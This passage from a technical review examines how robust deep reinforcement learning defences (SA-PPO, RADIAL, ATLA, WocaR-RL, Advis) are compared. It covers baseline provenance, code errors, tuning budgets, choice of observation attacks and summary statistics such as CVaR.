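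Oikarinen and colleagues started RADIAL-DQN from the same vanilla agent "to have a fair comparison", arguing that "the difference in performance is caused by the robust training procedure". A shared start rules out one alternative explanation, that the winning method began with a better agent. But the new loss function is only one part of a robust training procedure. In Li and colleagues' comparison, RADIAL-DQN learned from batches of 128 examples, and the other methods from batches of 32 or 16. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger batch made RADIAL-DQN's training less stable. Giving each method its authors' settings is reasonable, but the result then compares whole training procedures.

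To see what a shared start does to the statistics, write the score of method A in one run from starting agent k as

y = μ_A + u_k + w_Ak + v

Here μ_A is the method's true average. The term u_k is the advantage that starting agent k gives to every method, and w_Ak is the extra advantage it gives to method A in particular. The last term, v, is the luck of the remaining training. When methods A and B start from the same agent, u_k cancels out of the difference between them, much as an easy episode cancels when two agents share an episode seed. The other two terms remain. If w and v have standard deviations σ_w and σ_v, and each method trains n agents from the one starting agent, then

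variance of the difference = 2σ_w² + 2σ_v²/n

More runs from the same starting agent shrink only the second part. With invented values of σ_w = 300 and σ_v = 600, five runs per method from one starting agent give a standard error of 569, while one run per method from each of five starting agents gives 424. Both designs use the same number of robust training runs, but the second requires training four more vanilla agents first.

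Li and colleagues plot each method's training over five random seeds. If all five runs started from the same released agent, the plotted spread excludes variation from the first 6 million steps, and would be smaller than the spread from training each defence from scratch.

It is unclear how large σ_w is in practice. For RoadRunner, Wu and Vorobeychik had two released versions of RADIAL-DQN. They used the second, stronger version as the baseline, but started most of their own training from the first, weaker one because it led to better results. On ProcGen, by contrast, Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL-PPO did about equally well whether it started from a fully trained vanilla agent or from scratch.

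For some defences, using a shared agent can remove the problem. The observation filters that Mohan and colleagues tested do not change the agent's weights, so every filter can protect the same frozen agent and none can gain an advantage from a better training seed. SA-DQN, RADIAL and the other defences that change the weights cannot be tested this way.

### How to tell where a baseline came from

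Papers do not always make it clear which agents they tested. Wu and Vorobeychik are the most explicit. Besides the three Atari baselines, they name the released vanilla PPO and RADIAL-PPO agents as their baselines on ProcGen. They describe fairness in terms of equal frames and equal tests, not the use of released files. Oikarinen and colleagues give fairness as a reason for sharing a starting agent, which is different from using a released agent as a baseline.

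Liang and colleagues write that they "reproduce" the ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO results for their comparison with WocaR-RL, which could mean retraining the methods, testing released agents or reprinting scores. They probably reprinted at least the ATLA row for Hopper, since it is identical to the one published in 2021. For Atari, they state that all the baselines trained for 6 million frames on the same hardware, and the main text does not mention released files. Their RADIAL-DQN agent has a natural return of 1178 on BankHeist, compared with 1349.5 for the released one, so it is probably a different agent, or the same agent in a differently prepared game.

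Even training times may be copied from an earlier paper. Liang and colleagues give roughly 35 hours for SA-DQN and 17 for RADIAL-DQN, the same times that Oikarinen and colleagues had measured on their machine. If these figures were copied, the comparison with WocaR-DQN's 18 hours uses times measured on different hardware.

Li and colleagues say that they trained all the baselines in their comparison, but their RADIAL-DQN results cast some doubt on this. Their RADIAL-DQN agents closely resemble the released ones in action certification rate, the share of an agent's actions that provably cannot change under any perturbation within the budget.

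| Game | RADIAL-DQN in Oikarinen and colleagues | RADIAL-DQN in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Freeway | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Pong | 0.894 | 0.898 |
| RoadRunner | 0.994 | 0.994 |

Separate training runs could agree this well by chance, particularly where the rate is close to its maximum of 1, but chance is a less likely explanation for the match on Pong. SA-DQN's rate on RoadRunner differs much more, at 0.602 in the first paper and 0.819 in the second. Li and colleagues may have reported results for the released RADIAL-DQN agents and their own SA-DQN agents. If so, the RADIAL-DQN rows would represent one training run chosen by the method's inventors, and the shared starting point would not guarantee that the rest of the training was comparable. Naming the checkpoint file or training seed in each table would show which agents were used.

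## What can go wrong when the baseline is retrained?

Researchers who retrain a rival defence can train it under the same conditions as their own method, but they also have to write the code, choose the settings and judge when training has finished. A mistake in any of these usually weakens the baseline and makes the new method look better, so they have little incentive to look for it.

Small changes in training can greatly alter a retrained agent's return. RADIAL-DQN trains its network to keep a gap between the value ranges of good and bad actions, and a coefficient c sets the size of the gap. Oikarinen and colleagues got a natural return of 44,495 on RoadRunner with c = 0.5, but only 20,385 with c = 0.25 and 4870 with c = 0.75. They also retrained SA-DQN with interval bound propagation, the method RADIAL uses to calculate bounds, which takes little compute. On BankHeist, the resulting agent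 had a natural return of zero, compared with 1237.6 for the released SA-DQN agent. Using the same bound calculation for both methods would therefore have made the baseline too weak for a fair comparison.

### A rerun that fell short of the original

Oikarinen and colleagues retrained SA-PPO with its original code, but for 4.1 million steps instead of about two million. On Walker2d they also used ε = 0.075 instead of Zhang and colleagues' 0.05. The table compares natural returns, with standard deviations over 50 episodes in brackets. For the rerun, the standard deviations are calculated from the printed standard errors.

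| Task and agent | Original, 2020 | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, vanilla PPO | 4620 (38) | 3635 (359) |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO with convex relaxation | 4487 (61) | 3776 (1315) |
| Hopper, vanilla PPO | 3168 (542) | 2741 (890) |
| Hopper, SA-PPO with convex relaxation | 3704 (2) | 3585 (399) |

On Walker2d, the new SA-PPO agent scored 710 points less than the original and was far less consistent. The larger perturbation budget used in training is an obvious possible cause. If a policy's output shifts in proportion to the perturbation, the SA penalty grows with the square of ε, so the same penalty weight κ produces a penalty 2.25 times as large at ε = 0.075 as at 0.05. The training details for the rerun include no new search for κ. A penalty that is too heavy could stop the agent from learning to walk well.

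But vanilla PPO has no penalty and no training budget, and its score fell even more, by 984 points. On Hopper, where both groups used ε = 0.075, both agents also scored lower in the rerun. The cause may therefore be something that affected all the reruns, such as the longer training or a difference in the software or in how the two groups ran their tests. Bad luck with training seeds could also explain much of the drop, since each score appears to describe a single agent. We can't tell from the tables which of these explanations is right.

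RADIAL-PPO's apparent advantage depends on which SA-PPO agent it is compared with. Its natural return on Walker2d was 5252, 1475 points more than the retrained SA-PPO agent's but only 765 more than the original's. On Hopper, under the MAD attack at 0.075, RADIAL-PPO scored 3252, the retrained SA-PPO agent 3165 and the original 3443. The original agent would have ranked first there despite training for half as long, although RADIAL-PPO's score is not convincingly different from either SA-PPO agent's.

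A quick first step would be to run the released SA-PPO agent through the new test. If it still scored about 4487, the test would not be the cause. The next step would be to train SA-PPO with each of the four combinations of budget and training length, to separate their effects. Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to train a RADIAL-PPO agent on a desktop processor, and SA-PPO takes about 50% longer. Training five agents for each combination would take about a day and a half.

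### An error that later code inherited

Even the inventors' own code for a defence may not do what their paper describes. Andam and colleagues examined the public code for these defences while writing their own versions, and published their findings in September 2026. Researchers had often built one defence on another's code. WocaR-RL's code extends ATLA's, which extends SA-PPO's, so a mistake in SA-PPO's code could spread to the other two.

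They found one in SGLD, the noisy search that one version of SA-PPO uses to find the most damaging observation. The search should take K steps of this form:

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ + η ∇R(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) · ζ ), starting from ŝ₀ = s

R(ŝ) measures how far the agent's output at ŝ differs from its output at the true state s. The step size is η = ε/K, ζ is random noise, β controls its strength, and "proj" keeps the result within the budget. R has its lowest possible value, zero, at s, so the gradient there is also zero, and without noise the search would never leave its starting point.

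The original code scales the noise incorrectly. According to Andam and colleagues, the search therefore becomes almost plain gradient ascent when η is small. That would happen if the code multiplied the noise by η once too often. The size of the noise relative to the budget ε = Kη would then be

- correct version: √(2/(βη)) / K
- faulty version: √(2η/β) / K

Training raises ε gradually from near zero. When ε is 1 per cent of its final value, the correct noise is ten times larger relative to the budget than at the end of the schedule, while the faulty noise is ten times smaller relative to the budget, so the faulty search barely moves away from s. Since R grows roughly with the square of the distance, a search that covers a tenth of the available distance finds about a hundredth of the true penalty. Until ε has grown, the agent therefore trains as though it were already robust.

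It is unclear how much this error affects returns. Andam and colleagues compared how well different search methods estimate the penalty, but not the returns of agents trained with and without the error. In the 2020 results, SA-PPO with SGLD had a higher worst attacked return than the convex relaxation version on all three tasks, including 6074 against 4690 on Humanoid. If the released code produced those agents, the error did not prevent them from outperforming the convex relaxation version. A weak penalty early in training might help by letting the agent learn the task first. RADIAL-PPO's training on MuJoCo similarly begins with about a million ordinary steps.

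Following the paper instead of the code can also introduce errors. The SGLD formula in the 2020 appendix has a minus sign in front of the gradient, although the search is meant to maximise R. Copied literally, the formula would search for the least damaging observation.

### The code as run and the paper as written

Andam and colleagues also report that RADIAL-PPO's code uses a different loss from the one in its paper. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one and multiplies this ratio, r, by the action's advantage, A, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected. The paper's loss uses the lowest r an attacker could cause if A is positive and the highest if A is negative, then takes the smaller of r·A and the same product with r clipped to a narrow range. The code calculates both products for the lowest, highest and unperturbed ratios, and takes the smallest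 of the six.

These formulas give the same result whenever the bounds are valid. The smallest term always comes from the lowest ratio when A is positive and from the highest ratio when A is negative. The extra terms never change the minimum, so the difference between the formulas should not, on its own, change the trained agent.

Other differences are more substantial. The original WocaR-RL code leaves out the extra weight that the SA penalty should have in critical states. It also works out which actions an attacker could cause with a fixed perturbation of 0.01 on every task, although the attack budget is 0.075 on Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah. The new versions by Andam and colleagues make several such changes:

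| Defence | Original code | New version |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO with SGLD | Noise scaled incorrectly | Noise scaled as in the formula, with a third search method as an option |
| WocaR-RL | No state weights, perturbation fixed at 0.01 | State weights in the algorithm, perturbation rises to the full budget |
| ATLA | Full budget from the start | Budget rises gradually while the agent trains |
| PA-ATLA | Attack objective recommended for discrete actions | Attack objective recommended for continuous actions |

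A released WocaR-RL checkpoint comes from the original code, while an agent retrained from the paper's description would have the state weights, so the two agents use different methods under the same name. The published scores are evidence about the code, but the theoretical arguments concern the method in the paper. Some of the changes may also make the baseline stronger. For example, Andam and colleagues consider the gradual budget important for getting ATLA to converge.

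A group could check its retrained baseline by first trying to reproduce a published score in the original environment. If the baseline's code and paper differ, the group could train both versions and label them separately. Reproducing published scores on MuJoCo has become awkward because the old checkpoints load only with their original code and depend on "-v2" environments, which nobody maintains any more. Andam and colleagues use "-v5", so they had to retrain every baseline. If a retrained baseline scores below its published figure, the cause could be the new environment or the new code.

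### Equal steps are not equal work

Andam and colleagues trained every defence for two million steps with the same small network, but the computing time still varied widely. The table gives the hours per agent on HalfCheetah and the number of steps each method could have completed in the 2.19 hours that SA-PPO needed. Advis, the new defence from Andam and colleagues, reweights ordinary training episodes to estimate the return under attack.

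| Method | Hours for 2 million steps | Steps in 2.19 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 1.18 | 3.7 million |
| Advis | 0.87 | 5.0 million |
| Advis, batch size close to the baselines' | 1.67 | 2.6 million |
| SA-PPO | 2.19 | 2.0 million |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2.40 | 1.8 million |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 1.8 million |
| ATLA | 2.53 | 1.7 million |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 1.0 million |

With equal computing time, PA-ATLA would get about half as many steps as SA-PPO. But training times partly reflect how each program runs. Advis finished sooner than vanilla PPO despite doing more calculation, because it collected experience from five copies of the environment at once, rather than the baselines' two, and learned from larger batches. With a batch size similar to theirs, Advis took nearly twice as long as before, though it was still the fastest of the defences.

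"Equal steps" is also ambiguous for ATLA and PA-ATLA, because their attackers also learn by interacting with the environment. In Andam and colleagues' algorithm, the agent and the attacker each get up to two million steps. Collecting experience took 0.77 hours for ATLA and 0.38 for SA-PPO. If the limit covered both the agent's and the attacker's steps, an ATLA agent would get only one million. That would be the right limit for training on a physical robot, where every step causes wear, but computing time matters more in a simulator.

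A fixed number of steps can also be too few for a defence that learns slowly. Andam and colleagues left out ACoE, a 2025 defence by Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, because it had not converged after two million steps. ACoE trains two additional networks, so it may need longer, but poor settings or a coding mistake could also have kept it from converging. Leaving it out avoids a misleadingly low score but hides that one competing defence was not properly tested. Andam and colleagues could have reported its score after two million steps beside one from a longer run. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues chose training lengths that let the agents converge, with two million steps for Hopper and Walker2d and ten million for Humanoid.

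### Taking a defence apart

Several defences include the SA penalty alongside their own new component. Andam and colleagues removed it from every method except SA-PPO, to isolate what each one contributes. In a companion paper, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, put it back. These are the worst attacked returns:

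| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty alone | 3796 | 1129 | 401 |
| WocaR-RL without the SA penalty | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with the SA penalty | 4397 | 1151 | 4444 |
| RADIAL-PPO without the SA penalty | 4028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL-PPO with the SA penalty | 4614 | 1054 | 3977 |

On Walker2d, WocaR-RL's own component looks almost useless when tested alone, and the SA penalty also does badly alone, but together they reach a return of 4444. Adding the component to the SA penalty raises the return by 4043 points on Walker2d but by only 22 on Hopper. The exact gains are uncertain because each figure comes from an agent selected for its performance under attack, but a difference of 4000 points is hard to dismiss.

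Removing the SA-style penalty changes WocaR-RL but not RADIAL-PPO. Liang and colleagues designed WocaR-RL with the penalty, so the version without it is only part of their method. RADIAL-PPO never had one, so adding it creates a new combination. In the comparison without the penalty, Advis came first on Walker2d with 2155, less than half of what WocaR-RL scored with it. Advis's first place on that task therefore depended on removing part of WocaR-RL. This does not show that WocaR-RL is the better method, because Advis might also improve with an SA penalty.

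Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the components work well together. For RADIAL, they prove a bound of this form:

return lost to the attack ≤ RADIAL's term + C · average distance between the normal and attacked action distributions

RADIAL's term measures how bad the attacked actions are in the states the agent normally visits. An attacker can also steer the agent into other states, which the second term accounts for. The SA penalty reduces the second term, so training with both addresses the whole bound. However, C is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and this factor is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore far too loose to predict an agent's return, and it cannot explain why the combination helps so much more on Walker2d than on Hopper.

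Using the same network for every method can also remove part of a defence. The strongest version of ATLA in 2021 had a memory of past observations and the SA penalty, while the retrained version has neither. A comparison could include each defence as originally designed, and separately test what each new component adds to a common base. This would add little training time, since the SA penalty increased it only from 2.49 to 2.76 hours for WocaR-RL and from 2.40 to 2.53 hours for RADIAL-PPO.

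### What an equal tuning budget would require

Andam and colleagues searched for good settings for every method in their comparison, but the searches differed in size. For SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, the listed values give 24 combinations if the policy and value networks share a learning rate, or 72 if each network has its own. For Advis, they give 135. Advis also has three ways to estimate the return under attack and three possible losses, and the best loss differed between tasks.

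A larger search inflates the winning score, just as choosing the best of more training runs does. Suppose the settings made no real difference and scores varied only by chance, with the same invented standard deviation of 800 as before. The best of 135 scores would then be about 180 points higher on average than the best of 72, and about 530 points higher than the best of 24. Advis's lead over the runner-up was 83 points on HalfCheetah, 441 on Hopper and 531 on Walker2d. A larger search could account for a meaningful part of those leads, though this does not show that luck produced them.

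The range of the search matters as well as its size. Oikarinen and colleagues, who invented RADIAL, gave its loss and the ordinary PPO loss equal weight on MuJoCo. Andam and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. If the coefficient multiplies RADIAL's loss, that loss got at most a tenth of the ordinary loss's weight. Their library also offers the original weighted average, in which a coefficient of 0.1 would give RADIAL's loss nine times the weight of the ordinary one. Under either formula, they didn't test equal weighting. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues had tried penalty weights up to 1.0, while Andam and colleagues stopped at 0.1, although the two programs may scale the penalty differently.

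An equal tuning budget would therefore need more than a matching number of trials:

- Each search should include the settings that the method's inventors published.
- The count should include runs from the new method's development. A group may have tried hundreds of versions of its own defence before the official search began.
- The group should decide in advance whether to equalise the number of trials or the computing time. Equal trials favour defences with few settings, because 24 trials can cover one setting finely but five only coarsely.
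- The final scores should come from newly trained agents and attackers. Andam and colleagues chose each method's settings by their results against the full set of attacks, which probably makes the reported returns slightly too high.

Tuning on one task and reusing the settings on others would reduce both the computation needed and the selection effect. Oikarinen and colleagues chose most of RADIAL-DQN's settings on Pong and kept them for the other Atari games. However, a defence might need different settings on each task.

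Tuning all six defences equally would probably have added only modestly to the computing time needed for testing. Training one agent with each defence on HalfCheetah took about 15 hours in total, so trying 24 settings of each defence with three seeds per setting would take roughly 1,080 hours. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 processor-hours per environment to attack the six defences they reported. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a training run may use more than one processor core.

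## How does the choice and tuning of attacks affect the comparison?

Apart from sampling noise, the return measured under an attack is at least as high as the true worst-case return, so a defence can rank first because the attacks used against it were weak.

The 2020 results of Zhang and colleagues on Walker2d show how much depends on one attack:

| Attack | Vanilla PPO | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
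|---|---|---|
| None | 4620 | 4487 |
| Random noise | 4480 | 4475 |
| MAD | 4469 | 4343 |
| Robust Sarsa | 914 | 2168 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 927 | 2076 |

Under the MAD attack, the undefended agent kept 97 per cent of its return and ranked slightly ahead of the defended agent, SA-PPO. Under Robust Sarsa, SA-PPO scored 1,254 points more than the undefended agent. MAD looks for the largest change in the agent's action, and the undefended agent could apparently cope with most of those changes.

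Oikarinen and colleagues used only MAD to compare RADIAL-PPO with SA-PPO on MuJoCo. They also tried a second attack, which simulates three steps ahead and pushes the robot away from its expected course, but only on RADIAL-PPO. It did about as much damage as MAD, but it was a preliminary version that was not designed to lower the return directly. Their table therefore does not show which defence would do better under the Robust Sarsa attack.

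Learned attacks can also fail to expose a vulnerable agent. Sun and colleagues attacked a vanilla DQN agent on RoadRunner with a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of the usual 1/255. SA-RL reduced the agent's return only from 46,278 to 43,615, while PA-AD reduced it to zero after the same number of training steps. Someone testing only with SA-RL might have concluded that the undefended agent was robust.

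Comparing results at different budgets can reveal a weak attack without new experiments. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can make any change that a budget of 0.075 allows, so an agent's true worst-case score cannot rise as the budget grows. In Oikarinen and colleagues' results on Walker2d, however, SA-PPO scores 3264 under MAD at 0.075 and 3652 at 0.15. The rise could be due to chance, but 3264 is the better upper estimate of SA-PPO's worst-case score at both budgets. Using it would widen RADIAL-PPO's lead at 0.15 from 243 points to 632.

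### When a defence has trained against the attack

ATLA trains against SA-RL attackers and PA-ATLA against PA-AD attackers. Sun and colleagues report how both defences did under both attacks:

| Task | ATLA under SA-RL | PA-ATLA under SA-RL | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1772 | 1529 | 1232 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | 3663 | 3450 | 1224 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5058 | 4872 | 2576 | 3840 |
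| Ant | 3765 | 3694 | 220 | 2986 |

On all four tasks, each defence ranks first under the attack it trained against. ATLA leads by only 71 to 243 points, while PA-ATLA leads by 1,024 to 2,766. Testing with PA-AD alone would still have overstated PA-ATLA's worst return under attack on Hopper by 992 points. The SA-RL scores may also reflect unequal attack searches, since ATLA's score on Hopper is identical to the one in the 2021 paper that introduced ATLA.

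An older attack can expose a weakness that newer ones miss. In Andam and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, PA-ATLA scored higher than Advis under both SA-RL (4701 against 2155) and PA-AD (3737 against 3620). Under the older Robust Sarsa attack, PA-ATLA scored 1624 and Advis 3190, so Advis's lowest return under attack was higher than PA-ATLA's. Across six defences and three tasks, Robust Sarsa gave the lowest return in ten of the 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD accounted for more than half of the attackers.

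All these attacks make small, bounded changes to each component of the observation. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) instead altered whole Atari screens in ways that did not depend on the agent, such as blurring, rotating or shifting the image. Shifting the Pong screen by one or two pixels in each direction reduced the score to −21. Agents trained without a defence withstood several of these changes better than adversarially trained ones. These results do not contradict SA-DQN's scores within its budget, because a one-pixel shift can turn a black pixel white, which exceeds that budget. But a defence's lead under bounded attacks may not carry over to other disturbances.

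### Do the best attack settings transfer between agents?

A learned attacker has its own training settings, and poor settings produce a weak attacker. Andam and colleagues trained six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD. The versions covered every combination of six learning rates for each of the attacker's two networks, two activation functions, three levels of encouragement to explore and two limits on the size of a policy update.

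For each defence, they picked out the 5 per cent of configurations that reduced its return most, which is about 22. They then measured how far these sets overlapped, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = number of configurations in both sets / number in at least one set

If two sets of 22 configurations share four, they contain 40 different configurations, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 4/40 = 0.10. J is 1 for identical sets and would be about 0.03 for two sets picked at random. Andam and colleagues found low similarity between the defences and concluded that the best attack settings do not transfer from one defence to another.

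The overlap does not show how large an error a tester would make by reusing old settings, because the 30th-best configuration may do almost as much damage as the 10th-best. Chance also affects the overlap, since training the same 432 attackers against the same agent with new seeds would probably change which ones ranked highest. The overlap between two such repeats would be a useful baseline. A more informative test would be to attack each agent with the settings that worked best against another, and report how much higher its return is than under its own best settings.

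Zhang and colleagues ran the Sarsa attack on Humanoid with and without the extra training term used in Robust Sarsa. Adding the term lowered the return under attack of SA-PPO with convex relaxation from 6241 to 4707, but raised that of vanilla PPO from 716 to 1036. Their main table gives vanilla PPO's lowest return under attack as 884, so the version without the term, reported only in the appendix, was a stronger attack on vanilla PPO than any in that table.

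### What a large search costs

In their main comparison, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier papers had typically used between 30 and 200:

| Attack | Configurations | Attackers, with three seeds each |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 |

Every attacker was scored over 1,000 episodes. Testing six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. The attackers for one agent trained for about 4.2 billion steps in total, about 2,000 times as many as the agent itself.

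Random search takes less compute than a full grid search. If a share q of all settings produces strong attackers, the chance that n random draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 5 per cent, that chance is 30 per cent for seven draws and 94 per cent for 56, but with q = 1 per cent, it is only 43 per cent even for 56 draws. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random settings of Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA. None of these searches beat the strongest attack from the full grid, but the larger ones came closer to it.

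### Giving every agent the same search

Researchers usually choose attack settings for the agents in their own paper. If a later group reuses those settings, the attacks are tuned to the weaknesses of the released baseline but not to those of the new agent, so the new defence may score higher without being more robust.

Old checkpoints also face more attacks over time, and the estimates for vanilla PPO on Hopper have fallen as a result. A new agent has faced only one group's attackers, so comparing its score with the lowest ever published for an old agent would favour the new one. The comparison can instead favour the baseline if a group attacks its own agent thoroughly but tests the baseline only with default attack settings.

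A fair comparison gives each agent, released or retrained, the same search budget. The number of attackers, their training steps and seeds, the range of settings and the number of test episodes should match. If the strongest attacker against one agent uses the highest learning rate in the grid, the search should extend to higher rates for every agent.

Testers can also run attackers trained against one agent on the others. This needs no further training, and any lower return it finds is a valid upper estimate of the agent's worst-case return. But even if testers search equally hard for attacks on every agent, they may find a stronger attack against one than against another, because some agents are harder for an attacker to learn to exploit.

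### Mean, median, minimum or the worst few per cent

A large search produces hundreds of returns for each agent, and the choice of summary can decide the ranking. Andam and colleagues recommend the minimum or the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages the returns under the most damaging share α of attackers. If R₁ is the lowest of N returns, R₂ the next lowest and so on, then

CVaR at α = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k, where k = αN

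They illustrate the choice with five agents, each facing 432 PA-AD attackers. They judge Agent 5 the most robust because no attacker made it fail catastrophically. Agent 1 ranked first by both mean and median, but it failed catastrophically against some attackers.

For example, of two hypothetical agents, agent X scores 3000 against 410 attackers and 100 against the other 22, while agent Y scores 2500 against all 432.

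| Summary | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2852 | 2500 |
| Median | 3000 | 2500 |
| Minimum | 100 | 2500 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 100 | 2500 |
| CVaR at 0.10 | 1516 | 2500 |
| CVaR at 0.50 | 2705 | 2500 |

An attacker who knows which settings work will use one of the 22 that defeat agent X. The mean would be the right summary only if attackers picked settings at random from this grid.

The mean and CVaR also depend on how many useless attackers the grid contains. Adding 432 attackers that leave agent X with 3000 would raise its mean to 2926. Its CVaR at 0.05 would rise from 100 to 1516, because the worst 5 per cent would include 43 attackers instead of 22. Its minimum would still be 100. CVaR values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used similar grids.

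Sun and colleagues mark the agent with the highest mean return over five attacks as the most robust. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher mean than ATLA (3259 against 3178) but a lower minimum (1042 against 1224). SA-PPO leads in the mean only because one of the five is random noise rather than a deliberate attack. Without it, the means would be 2857 for SA-PPO and 2991 for ATLA.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* reports that an undefended agent had an average success rate of 73.3 per cent across 21 attack settings, but only 2.5 per cent in the worst one. Eleven of the 21 settings were random sensor faults.

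In Andam and colleagues' results for Walker2d, the ranking of the defences depends on α. Advis has a minimum return of 2155, compared with 401 for SA-PPO, which they call SA-Reg. Advis has the higher CVaR up to an α of about 0.02, and SA-PPO leads above that. If the calculation pooled all 2,328 attackers, 0.02 corresponds to about 47 of them. SA-PPO also has the higher natural return, 6129 against 4627, so it probably keeps more of its return against weak attackers. An engineer who expects a determined attacker would choose Advis, while one who expects mostly poorly tuned attacks might prefer SA-PPO.

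Even the lowest score across attackers can hide variation between episodes. Andam and colleagues score each attacker by the interquartile mean of the agent's returns, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the episodes. SA-PPO's lowest score on Walker2d is 401, with a standard deviation of 2097. If its returns fell into two clusters, one near 400 and one near 6000, that standard deviation would put about 17 per cent of episodes in the higher cluster. The ordinary mean would then be about 1340, more than three times the reported score. Advis would still lead, but by at most about half the reported margin.

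### The lowest of many noisy scores

A weak search for attacks makes an agent look too robust, but taking the lowest of many scores biases the estimate of its robustness downward. Each score is an average over a limited number of episodes, so some are too low by chance, and the lowest score tends to be one of those.

Suppose that all the attackers are equally strong and that the agent's returns have a standard deviation of 1200, about the same as for the 2020 SA-PPO agent on Walker2d. If the scores' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest score will on average fall below the true one by this many points:

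| Attackers tried | 50 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 347 | 78 |
| 200 | 466 | 104 |
| 2,328 | 590 | 132 |

The error is smaller if one attacker is clearly stronger than the rest. It distorts a comparison most when one agent's returns vary more than the other's. With 2,328 attackers and 50 episodes each, the error would lower the score of an agent whose returns have a standard deviation of 100 by only about 49 points. That agent would then appear 541 points better than the more erratic agent, even if their true worst returns under attack were equal.

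Random restarts of one attack raise the same problem. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* describes a check that ran PGD from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate. The rates were 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with a single run, and the three methods ranked the same. Each run had 120 outcomes, one for each of four robots in 30 episodes. If those outcomes were independent, chance alone would put the lowest of five runs about 4 points below their average. The runs shared the same maps, which probably makes the effect smaller, but part of the drop may still be noise.

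The remedy is to pick the most damaging attacker and then score it again on new episodes. Those episodes played no part in the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the agent's return under that attacker. The agent's true worst-case return may be lower, since a stronger attacker may exist. Andam and colleagues' search needs about 2.3 million test episodes per agent, so another 1,000 would add less than 0.05 per cent.

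### A check that needs no attacker

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a test called Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. It requires no attack settings. At each step, the tester does the following:

1. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the value the network could give each action under any perturbation within the budget.
2. Keep every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. No attacker within the budget can make the agent choose any of the others.
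3. Take the remaining action that the agent rates lowest when it sees the true observation, then repeat from the new state.

For example, suppose an agent rates "left" at 5.0, with bounds of 4.6 and 5.4, "right" at 4.8, with bounds of 4.3 and 5.2, and "fire" at 3.0, with bounds of 2.5 and 3.5. The highest lower bound is 4.6, which rules out "fire" because its upper bound is below that. Of the two remaining actions, the test takes "right" because the agent rates it lower.

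GWC can give a very different picture from PGD. These are returns at a budget of 1/255:

| Game and agent | PGD | GWC |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,445 | 45,770 |
| RoadRunner, undefended A3C | 31,040 | 0 |
| Pong, undefended A3C | 21 | −21 |

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN have almost the same return on RoadRunner under PGD, but they are at opposite extremes under GWC, where SA-DQN's return is zero. A real attack might not be able to reduce it that far. The bounds calculated for GWC can be too wide, so the test may take actions that no allowed perturbation could cause. This could favour RADIAL-DQN, whose training uses such bounds to keep the value ranges of good and bad actions apart.

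GWC can also be too optimistic, because the action with the lowest rating now may not lead to the lowest return over the whole episode, and the agent's ratings may be wrong. A stricter measure, Absolute Worst-Case Reward, covers every sequence of actions that the bounds allow. If the agent and the game are both deterministic, it gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true worst case. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Twenty steps with two possible actions each give more than a million sequences.

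Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures by testing whether a RADIAL-DQN agent scores its first point on Freeway within 80 steps. The measures agreed in every episode at three budgets. At two others, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC overstated the agent's robustness in the remaining three. This is encouraging, but the task is far shorter and simpler than a full game of RoadRunner. Neither measure in its current form works on MuJoCo, because the agent has infinitely many possible actions.

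## How far do rankings of the same defences differ between papers?

Three recent papers tested several of the same defences on the same MuJoCo tasks, with the usual perturbation budgets. Each introduced a new defence and retrained older ones as baselines. Their results differ on which older defence is the most robust, and on HalfCheetah two of the papers rank the same pair in opposite order, both by wide margins.

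### Three sets of retrained agents

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) introduced VALT in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. VALT derives a damaging attacker from the agent's own value estimates instead of training one in the environment. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer steps than PPO because it reuses stored experience. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025) introduced BAR-PPO, which trains the agent on the observations that most change its choice of action. These are not always the observations that most reduce its return. Andam and colleagues introduced Advis in September 2026.

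None of the three papers used released agents for the older defences. They retrained and tested them as follows:

| | Nakanishi and colleagues | *On the Tension* | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the baselines | The inventors' | The inventors' | New library |
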